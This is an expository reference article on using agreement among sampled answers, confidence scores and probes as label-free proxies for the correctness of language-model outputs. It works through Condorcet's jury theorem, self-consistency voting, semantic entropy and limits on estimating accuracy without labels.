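# Internal consistency as a proxy for the correctness of language-model answers

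## What consistency signals measure and what verification requires

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. This process is partly random, so a model asked the same question ten times may give the same answer every time, or one answer six times and another four times. Internal consistency is how well a model's outputs, confidence and inner computations agree with one another. Researchers and companies use it as a stand-in for correctness when they cannot check answers directly. For example, they keep the answer that most samples share, or discard answers that come with low confidence. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) surveys such methods and calls the hypothesis behind them "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". Most of the dispute is about how closely consistency tracks correctness.

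### How a model samples an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An unlikely token drawn early can therefore change the rest of the answer.

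How random the draw is depends on a setting, the temperature T. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-support program with only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities come out at 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. At T = 0.5 the top option rises to 0.869, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.453.

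If each of those four tokens were a complete answer, a large batch of samples would show about 87% agreement at the low temperature and about 45% at the high one, even though the scores and the customer's problem are the same in both cases. Real answers usually come at the end of hundreds of tokens, so agreement is less closely tied to temperature than in this example, but an agreement figure still means little without the sampling settings.

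As T approaches zero, the draw settles on the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. This should give the same answer on every run, but answers from commercial services still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and change the accuracy.

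Some providers have also removed the temperature setting. Documentation from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone measuring agreement among such a model's answers has to use the provider's choice of randomness.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Checking an answer is routine when someone has already prepared the correct answer or a set of tests. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes four methods, all of which depend on this preparation. A program can compare the answer with the correct one letter by letter, test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, or run code against test cases. A second language model can also read the question, the correct answer and the candidate answer, and reply yes or no to whether the candidate is correct.

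A label is a trusted record of the correct answer to a question. A hard-to-check task is one with no practical, trusted procedure for determining whether an answer is correct. Tasks are hard to check for different reasons, which the classification in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) helps to separate. Arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification are "fully verifiable" because the question alone determines the answer. Medical diagnosis is "ideally verifiable" because it has a definite answer, though finding it may take more tests. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable" because what counts as a good answer depends partly on taste, and no further information would settle it.

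Majumdar's classes concern what determines the answer, though, not how hard it is to check. A very long program with a complete specification counts as fully verifiable, but an expert may still need weeks to check it. At the other end, it is unclear what it would mean for a poem to be correct, so the question of whether consistency tracks correctness there may have no answer. The most important cases are in between, where a right answer exists but the person who needs it lacks the resources to establish it or doesn't know how.

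Label-free verification means judging whether answers are correct without any labels for the questions at hand. People often want it because they have limited resources for checking. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that every check uses computation or an expert's time, so an organisation needs some signal to decide which outputs to check first. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) point out in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* that even when labels exist, confidentiality and compliance rules often stop financial firms from sharing them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, consider tasks beyond human ability, for which no person could write a label.

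Verification methods can be useful even without correctness labels. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined the scores of several imperfect verifiers without any labels, and typically matched or beat methods that used some. Measuring that performance still required benchmarks with answer keys. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets are also easier than real ones, and no technique they tried performed reliably well on the harder datasets they built.

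### Three families of signal

Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer to a question. If seven of ten samples give 42, the agreement is 0.7, and majority voting returns 42, the modal answer.

Confidence is a score the model attaches to an answer. It may come from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or from a rating the model writes when asked how sure it is.

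The last family uses the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers look for structure in these numbers, often with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from them.

The three signals do not necessarily measure the same thing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared them on the same questions, using five small models from the Qwen2.5 family. Before any adjustment, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with the probe readings (0.086, where 1 would be a perfect match). Ghosh and colleagues trained the probes to predict whether a model's samples would disagree, not whether its answer was right, so even a perfect probe of this kind would only measure agreement.

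### Descriptive and selective signals

Two definitions will help to keep the targets apart. The wording is this reference's own, since the literature has no settled pair of terms.

A *descriptive signal* is a quantity that summarises how a model answers. Computing it requires only the model and the question, so changing the answer key would not change its value.

A *selective signal* is a quantity that is reliably higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so people can use it to choose or filter answers. Whether a quantity is selective depends jointly on the model, the set of questions and their correct answers.

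Agreement is always descriptive, and on some sets of questions it is also selective. Problems arise when a reader moves from the first to the second without noticing. If a model gives the same answer nine times in ten, concluding that the answer is probably right requires the further premise that the model's frequent answers to similar questions tend to be true. The ten samples do not establish that premise. It may well hold for school arithmetic and fail for tax law, which is why the definition includes the word "reliably".

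Consistency and correctness differ in much the same way as reliability and validity, an older pair of terms from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what it is meant to measure. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too heavy, a person who weighs 70 kilograms can step on it ten times and read 72 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable, but its reading is wrong. Averaging the ten readings doesn't help, because averaging cancels errors in different directions and these are all in the same direction. The owner could tell from the readings alone whether the scale is erratic, but would need an object of known weight to discover that it reads two kilograms too heavy.

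If anything, the comparison understates the problem with language models. A scale that adds two kilograms to every reading still ranks people correctly by weight, and a single known weight is enough to correct all later readings. A model's repeated errors affect some questions but not others, so they can change the ranking, and correcting one answer may not help correct the next.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) examines recommendations between two alternatives where no ground truth is available. It tests whether a model repeats its preference over many runs, whether the preference survives a reordering of the options, and how far it holds as the context becomes more specific or broader. Recommendations that passed more of these tests also tended to be ones on which independent people agreed. This was true for all seven models examined, and the relationship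 was significant for six. That is some evidence that the tests measure more than a model's habits. But people can agree and be mistaken, and Vardi and Sedoc keep their measure distinct from correctness. They also say that showing that confidence scores predict correctness requires an independent criterion of correctness. The same requirement applies to any descriptive signal intended for selective use, even if using the signal may need no labels.

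### Ranking questions and choosing among answers

A selective signal can be used to *rank questions* by how likely the model's answer is to be right, or to *choose among answers* to a single question. A hospital that runs a model on a thousand questions but has staff to review only a hundred of the answers needs a ranking, so that reviewers can start with the answers most likely to be wrong. If the model has produced ten different answers to one question and a doctor must act on one of them, the doctor needs a way to choose among those answers, and knowing that the question is hard doesn't help with that.

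*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard questions right 5% of the time. It assigns confidence 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but every candidate answer to a given question has the same score, so the scores can't help choose between them. The paper also compared four ways of obtaining confidence, and the one whose confidence best matched accuracy was the least helpful for picking answers.

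The gap also appears in newer models. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four confidence scores computed from token probabilities on five reasoning models, using competition mathematics and hard science questions. For every model, every score was better at ranking questions by how likely the model was to get them right than at choosing among answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, choosing among answers was close to chance, though the scores still partly predicted which questions it would get right.

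Agreement, as defined above, is a single number per question, so it can rank questions but can't choose between answers to the same question. The corresponding measure for choosing is each answer's share of the samples, which always favours the most common answer. Even a very good second signal may fail to overturn that. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five samples give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The score separates right from wrong perfectly, but when the scores are added up as votes, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. The success or failure of a voting method is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the signal it uses.

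### Yardsticks

Four measures come up again and again in the experiments.

*Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's version, replaces each value with its position in the order, then computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports rank correlations between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in twelve experimental settings. All were positive, and none exceeded 0.6. Because an answer is either right or wrong, ties keep the coefficient below 1 even for a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If half the answers are right and no two scores are equal, the maximum is about 0.87, which is still well above 0.6.

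*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is easier to interpret than its name. Pick one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score, with half credit for a tie:

AUROC = Pr(score of correct > score of incorrect) + ½ Pr(scores equal).

A signal with no information gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The result depends heavily on which pairs of answers are compared. Zhou and colleagues imagine two questions with ten answers each. On one, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1. On the other, one answer is correct and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 when all twenty answers are pooled, but 0.5 when answers are compared only within each question. A pooled AUROC is therefore weak evidence of whether a signal can choose among answers to the same question.

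*Calibration error* measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The usual method sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Confidence scores can easily have a low calibration error without separating correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern on 842 questions. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.037 against 0.070), mostly because it stayed near the average accuracy, but agreement was about twice as good at separating questions the models got right from those they got wrong.

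The *risk–coverage curve*, which plots error rate against the share of questions answered, is the measure closest to practice. Only answers that score at or above a chosen threshold are accepted. Coverage is the share of questions with accepted answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold reduces coverage but should also reduce risk, and a signal is useful to the extent that risk falls.

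### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions several times, and the level of agreement among its answers to a question is either high or low. An answer key, which we have only because the example is invented, shows whether the most common answer to each question is right.

| Agreement | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 25 | 67% |
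| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| All questions | 60 | 40 | 60% |

If we accept only answers with agreement of at least 0.8, we keep 75 of the 100 answers, and 50 of those 75 are right. Coverage drops from 100% to 75%, and risk, the error rate among accepted answers, drops from 40% to 33%.

The AUROC compares each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, for 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher agreement in 50 × 15 = 750 pairs. Another 50 × 25 + 10 × 15 = 1,400 pairs are tied and count half, so the AUROC is (750 + 700) / 2,400, or about 0.60. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness is about 0.24. If agreement is treated as confidence, it exceeds accuracy by 0.9 − 0.67 = 0.23 on three quarters of the questions and by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on the rest, so the calibration error is 0.20.

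The signal is useful because high-agreement answers are right far more often than low-agreement ones. With some extra samples to measure agreement, a reviewer who has time to check 25 answers will find 15 errors by choosing the low-agreement group, compared with an average of 10 by choosing at random.

But 25 of the 40 errors are in the accepted group and have the same score as the 50 correct answers there, so no threshold can separate them. Any threshold stricter than "at least 0.9" would reject every answer. Taking more samples would only estimate the 0.9 more precisely. The filter also rejected 10 correct answers. Someone with the answer key could reduce the calibration error to zero by replacing 0.9 with 0.67 and 0.5 with 0.4. The AUROC would remain 0.60, because changing the two scores doesn't separate correct answers from errors within each group.

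Real data can show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues put financial exam and calculation questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and measured how consistent the answers stayed when the questions were reworded, reordered, translated or otherwise altered. This is a more demanding test than plain resampling. The models were also far more accurate than the imaginary one, with errors on about 9% of items. A filter at 0.8 kept 89.7% of the items and cut the error rate by about a third, to just under 6%. A filter unrelated to correctness would have kept about 90% of the errors. This one kept 60%, so consistency helped identify errors, but an analyst who checked only the rejected answers would still have missed most of them.

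## Why repeated agreement should favour the truth, and what the argument assumes

Suppose two students sit far apart in an exam and both give 1,847 as the result of a long calculation. A teacher who has lost the answer key will probably accept it. There are thousands of ways to get the calculation wrong, and two students who had each slipped would most likely have ended up with different numbers. The case for trusting agreement among a model's samples is much the same:

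1. A question has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones.
2. An attempt is therefore more likely to reach the correct answer than any particular wrong one.
3. Separate attempts err separately, so a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the next.
4. So the answer that most attempts share is probably correct, and the more of them share it, the more probable this becomes.

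The "therefore" in premise 2 is too strong an inference. The number of possible wrong answers depends on the question, but how often each one turns up depends on who is answering. If half the class falls for the same trap in the calculation, the teacher will see many identical wrong answers. Still, if premises 2 and 3 are both true, the conclusion is very strong, and the mathematics behind it is more than two centuries old.

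### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting between two options, one of them correct. Each of n voters (n is odd, to avoid ties) is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where the sum runs over every m larger than n/2, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick which m voters are right. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1.

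If each voter is right 60% of the time, all three voters in a group of three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. For larger groups, *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) gives 0.753 with 11 voters and 0.979 with 101.

Adding voters two at a time shows why group size matters. A new pair can change the result only if the existing group was split by a single vote. The pair corrects a wrong majority if both new voters are right, and overturns a right one if both are wrong. When each voter is right 60% of the time, corrections outnumber new errors by 3 to 2, so the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. At 40% accuracy the ratio reverses, and the probability that the majority is right falls from 0.352 in a group of 3 to 0.247 in a group of 11 and 0.021 in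 a group of 101.

Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin proved that the theorem then requires only that voters be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If voters choose the correct one of five options 35% of the time, and no wrong option more than 20% of the time, a group of 101 gets the right answer with probability 0.974. The group's accuracy depends on the size of the lead. If the probabilities are 0.34 for the correct option and 0.33 for each of two wrong ones, the correct option is the outright winner among 1,001 voters with a probability of only 0.489.

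Independence is the harder condition to meet. Jurors who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake because they all heard the same witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a way around this, which is to ask whether the votes are independent once the shared influences are held fixed. They may well be, but then the voters must also be more often right than wrong given those same influences, which is hardly plausible in cases where an honest-seeming witness is lying. The more circumstances one holds fixed to secure independence, the harder it is to believe that voters are competent in all of them.

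### Sampling one model many times

Repeated samples from a single model have even more in common than jurors could, since they come from the same network, trained on the same text, and answer the same wording of the question. Yet once the model, settings and question are fixed, the samples are independent, because the software draws each one afresh from the same probabilities.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested premise 3 on records of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempting each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Across the whole set, attempts at the same problem were correlated at about 0.40, because attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail. With the problem held fixed, the remaining correlation was 0.0007. Premise 3 therefore holds in the sense the theorem needs, and the argument now depends on premise 2, which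 has to be true of this model on this particular question.

If it is false, more samples make matters worse. Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a. As samples accumulate, the share of votes for each answer approaches p(a), by the law of large numbers, so the vote converges on the modal answer. Nothing in the proof refers to the truth. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) supplies a bound on the speed of this. If the modal answer leads the runner-up by γ and there are A possible answers, then a vote among K samples returns the modal answer with probability at least

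1 − (A − 1) exp(−Kγ² / 2).

Because γ enters as a square, halving the lead quadruples the number of samples needed for the same exponential term.

Two invented questions show how much the distribution of wrong answers affects the vote. The model answers each question correctly in 40% of samples. On question A, one wrong answer makes up 50% of the samples, and various rare answers make up the remaining 10%. On question B, six different wrong answers make up 10% each. The table gives the probability that the vote is correct, with ties broken at random.

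| Samples in the vote | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 36% | 79% |
| 101 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

A record that only marks each sample right or wrong omits whether the wrong answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes this point about real evaluation logs, using a pool of 20 responses of which eight are correct. The expected accuracy of voting is 20.5% if the twelve wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% if they all differ.

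Agreement doesn't show which vote is correct either, since it is higher for the wrong one. With many samples, it settles at 0.5 on question A, where the vote is wrong, and at 0.4 on question B, where the vote is right.

The last clause of the argument, that wider agreement makes an answer more probable, also depends on the question. On question B, two samples match on the correct answer with probability 0.4² = 0.16 and on some wrong answer with probability 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so a matching pair is correct 73% of the time. Three matching samples are correct 91% of the time. On question A, ignoring the rare answers, a matching pair is correct with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25), or 39%, and a matching triple with probability 34%, so each further match makes the answer less likely to be correct.

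### Scattered and repeated errors

Most errors on question B are *scattered errors*, wrong answers that change from sample to sample and can therefore be detected by comparing samples. The most common error on question A is a *repeated error*, the same wrong answer in many samples, which measuring agreement cannot detect. A single wrong answer could be either kind, because the difference is in how the model's answers are distributed over many samples.

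Real models make both scattered errors and errors that repeat the same wrong answer. In the records that Bay and Yearick analysed, the correct answer took more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%. So on a quarter of the problems, voting picked the correct answer only because the wrong samples were split among different answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues note an extreme case where an answer with 20% of the samples wins because the other 80% are all different.

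On the remaining 55% of problems the most common answer was wrong, and further sampling could not help. Accuracy had levelled off by about 64 samples. Over a set of questions, voting accuracy cannot settle above the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, a limit Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. Yet at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, so the model often produced a right answer that voting did not select.

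Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, examined questions where the most common answer was wrong, using 200 samples per problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 65–87% of the wrong responses, depending on the model. On AIME, a harder competition, the range was 20–63%. These figures would be too high for errors in general, because selecting questions where a wrong answer came first favours concentrated errors. But they weaken the inference that no single error is likely because many errors are possible. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so each question has 999 possible wrong answers, yet in the worst case well over half of the wrong responses were the same.

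Increasing the randomness of sampling does little to prevent repeated errors. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of the combinations of question and model. This makes sense if repeated errors have stable causes that lead many samples to the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* suggests several such causes, including a memorised shortcut, a widespread misconception, and a preference for an option based on its position in the list.

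### Self-consistency decoding

The best-known method built on the argument comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Prompt the model with worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. This is chain-of-thought prompting.
2. Sample many responses with some randomness. The main experiments used 40.
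3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most common answer.

Wang and colleagues stated the assumption as a hypothesis that correct reasoning processes, even diverse ones, tend to agree on a final answer more than incorrect processes do. When they used the vote instead of a single response from greedy decoding, accuracy on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and from 60.1% to 78.0% with a version of GPT-3.

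Voting can select a correct answer only if the model already gives that answer more often than any other, so it doesn't always help. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, voting moved the accuracy of the smallest model, UL2-20B, only from 50.4% to 50.5%. Condorcet's formula predicts no gain when there are two options and voters are right half the time. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, LaMDA-137B stayed at 8.2%.

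These results are from 2022, and voting improves accuracy less for stronger models on the same problems. In the records that Bay and Yearick used, Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 93% accuracy per sample on GSM8K and reached 97% with voting.

Self-consistency also requires final answers that a program can match. Numbers and option letters are easy to match, but two accurate biographies of the same person will differ in wording. Wang and colleagues suggested that the approach could extend to open-ended text, given a good way to measure whether two responses agree or contradict each other. Two later methods provide such measures.

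### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023 as a way to flag doubtful sentences in a longer text, and tried it on biographical passages written by GPT-3. The method samples several more responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original response with each new sample, for instance by asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. The fewer samples support a sentence, the worse its score. If a biography gives a birth year of 1954, the sentence looks doubtful when the other samples give five different years, but passes when they all give 1954, even if the person was born in 1951.

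The comparison can be much cruder than a judgement about support. One component of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a related checker, counts words. It pools the samples with the response under test and estimates each word's probability as its count plus one, divided by the total number of words plus the number of distinct words. It also adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. It treats a low probability as a warning. If the pool has 1,000 words, 200 of them distinct, a name that occurs ten times gets 11/1,200, or 0.009, and a name that occurs once, only in the response under test, gets 2/1,200, or 0.002. This method takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but word counts are a poor guide to what a sentence claims. For example, "He was convicted" and "he was never convicted" share most of their words.

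Semantic entropy deals with meaning more directly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question, ten in their main tests. Next they sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model decides, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally they compute the entropy of the groups,

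SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, P(c) is just the group's share of the samples. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. A split of seven, two and one gives 0.80, and ten different meanings give ln 10, about 2.30. High entropy is a sign of scattered errors.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions with six open models. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled examples. The grouping step also makes mistakes. For a question about the launch of a television service, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so the model looked uncertain when it was not.

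Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch *confabulations*, a narrower target than the "hallucinations" in their title. Confabulations are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude consistent errors caused by wrong training data (such as common misconceptions), falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. In the terms used here, semantic entropy detects scattered errors, and they say it does not help when outputs are systematically bad.

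Since their test counted wrong answers of every kind, they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of the errors models make. That inference seems hasty, because they withheld the reference passages that come with some of the datasets to make the questions harder and induce confabulations. The tests were therefore set up to produce the kind of error the method detects, and they don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

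### "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness"

The methods so far leave the model as it is and measure its agreement. The hypothesis that Liang and colleagues named "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" is about what happens when someone makes a model more consistent, and it tries to explain why the model's favourite answers should be true in the first place. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The text used to train a model consists mostly of correct statements, with a small share of errors that cleaning failed to remove.
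2. The model learns this text only as probabilities. The resulting vagueness makes its answers to the same question vary.
3. Removing the vagueness makes the model more certain of what it has learned, both right and wrong.
4. Since most of what it has learned is right, greater consistency raises correctness overall.

Liang and colleagues are careful to say that consistency does not directly imply correctness, hence the "almost".

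The premise that training text is mostly accurate is plausible for the corpus as a whole, but it is presented without measurement, and overall accuracy does not determine any particular answer. A corpus could be 95% accurate and still repeat a popular myth more often than its correction. For a question in tax law or medicine that only a few documents discuss, the overall accuracy of the internet is almost irrelevant.

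Liang and colleagues in effect concede part of this by attributing many of the negative results against such methods to test questions that the training text doesn't cover, such as new puzzles, or that nobody could answer without further information. That may be a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful, because people often want label-free verification for questions whose answers nobody has written down. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models to forecast events that happened after their training data ended, voting did no better than chance.

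A model can also give consistent answers for reasons unrelated to how well its training text covered the subject. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent without adding any knowledge. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* points out that later training to give responses people prefer can concentrate a model's probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, though it does not establish that this caused the errors it measured.

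The claim that consistency strengthens right and wrong answers alike is the best supported of the three, because it follows from convergence on the modal answer. On school and competition mathematics, voting has improved accuracy overall. The small Llama model that Bay and Yearick studied was right about 27% of the time with one sample and 45% with voting. But its modal answer was still wrong on more than half of the problems, so an average improvement doesn't show that a model's modal answers are mostly correct.

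Even if the hypothesis is right, agreement may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model might give the right answer 70% of the time on 80 out of 100 questions, and on each of the other 20 give one particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30%. One sample per question yields 56 + 6 = 62 correct answers on average, and voting with enough samples yields 80. Greater consistency has raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, as Liang and colleagues would predict. But agreement is about 70% on all 100 questions, so it doesn't show which 20 answers are wrong.

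## What can be inferred about accuracy without any labels

Even if agreement can't show which answers are wrong, it might, with further assumptions, show how many are. Without those assumptions, the same unlabelled answers are compatible with very different error rates. A trustworthy estimate of the overall error rate would help a hospital decide whether to use a model at all.

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.9 on every question in a large set. In one possible world 90% of its answers are right, and in another 50% are. The two worlds differ only in the answer key. The questions, answers, confidence scores, activations and any extra samples are the same in both, so a method that never uses the key must return the same accuracy estimate in both. An estimate of 90% would be 40 points too high in the second world. An estimate of 70% would be off by 20 points in each, which is the smallest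 possible worst-case error.

### Wang's theorems

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, applies this reasoning to calibration error. Write η(p) for the share of right answers among those with confidence p, so that the gap at that confidence is Δ(p) = η(p) − p. Wang assumes that the gap changes gradually: if two confidence levels differ by some amount, their gaps differ by at most L times that amount. The theorem then states that every estimator that uses no labels has, in some case, an expected error of at least

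min(L, 1) / 2.

If L is 1 or more, this is 0.5. Since the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 without looking at the data would do equally well in the worst case. The proof uses the fact that a perfectly calibrated model and one whose gap is min(L, 1) produce the same unlabelled data. Wang extends the conclusion to self-consistency and to using a second language model as a judge, however many samples or queries they use.

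Access to the model's weights and training data doesn't remove the need for labels. An auditor with this access and m labelled answers still has an estimation error of at least a constant times √(ε/m), where ε is the model's error rate. The access helps only if it narrows the possible gaps to a family described by a few parameters, and the auditor still needs labels to estimate those parameters.

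Choosing which answers to label, which Wang calls active querying, reduces the error. With m labels on randomly chosen answers, the best achievable error is of the order of (Lε/m)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. If the auditor can pick the confidence levels at which to obtain labels, this falls to the order of √(ε/m). For ε = 0.16, L = 2.5 and 10,000 labels, these give 0.034 and 0.004. The auditor uses half the labels to find where the model is overconfident or underconfident, and the other half to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever its direction is clear. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, 2,000 labels chosen this way brought the error below 0.01 for all three models.

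Active querying reduces the number of labels needed, but not to zero. Very few are needed, though, when the possible accuracies are as far apart as 90% and 50%. Suppose an auditor labels 20 random answers and concludes that the model is 90% accurate if at least 15 are right, and 50% accurate otherwise. The auditor will be wrong about 2% of the time if the true accuracy is 50%, and about 1% of the time if it is 90%.

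### How much the theorem rules out

The constant of 0.5 is slightly too high. Wang's proof uses a gap of 1 between confidence and accuracy at a confidence near 1 − ε, which would require an accuracy of 2 − ε or −ε, both impossible. The argument still works with a slightly smaller constant. At a confidence of 0.9, accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1, so calibration error can be anything from 0 to 0.9, and any estimate made without labels must be off by at least 0.45 at one of those extremes.

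A more serious fault is that Wang's companion result is false as stated. Wang claims that for every amount of miscalibration δ, any label-free estimator is off by at least δ/2 on some model with exactly that miscalibration. An estimator that always returns δ is exactly right about all such models. The proof supports only the weaker claim that any label-free estimator is off by at least δ/2 either on one of these models or on a perfectly calibrated one.

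The argument also assumes that the answer key could be different while the questions stay the same. This is reasonable for most facts about the world, but not for multiplication, because 7 × 8 can only be 56. A pocket calculator can therefore establish how accurately a model multiplies without using any labels. Wang applies the theorem to language-model judges regardless of their capability, but a judge that can solve the questions can also establish accuracy without labels. The theorem matters most for hard-to-check tasks, where nobody has a way to work out the answers.

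The theorem describes a worst case, and Wang's data are far from it. On MMLU, accuracy rose with confidence for all three models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Confidence therefore carried a lot of information about correctness, even though, by the theorem, it isn't guaranteed to carry any about calibration error.

Wang also tested whether confidence correlates with the size of the calibration gap. The correlation was not significant in 80% of model-benchmark pairs according to the abstract, or 89% according to the main text. These tests had little chance of detecting a correlation. The results include, more than once, a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give. With three points, only a perfect ordering could have counted as significant.

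A hospital that has seen a model do well on thousands of similar questions can reasonably consider it unlikely that the model is 50% accurate on the new ones. But that judgment relies on earlier labels and on the assumption that the new questions resemble the old ones.

### What agreement between two judges leaves open

Many label-free methods compare several judges, which may be models, simpler classifiers or people. Take questions with two possible answers, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two judges. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability that both are right is 1 − e₁ − e₂ + P(both wrong), where the last term is there because subtracting the two error rates removes the shared errors twice. Adding the cases where both are wrong gives

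agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2 × P(both wrong).

Anyone can measure the left side without labels, but the right side has three unknowns. Here are two ways for a pair of judges to agree on 90 out of 100 questions:

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Error rate of each judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 90 | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| Many shared errors | 50 | 10 | 40 | 45% |

If two judges disagree on ten of 100 questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. But their agreement on the other 90 questions sets no useful upper limit on the error rates, because both judges could be wrong on all 90.

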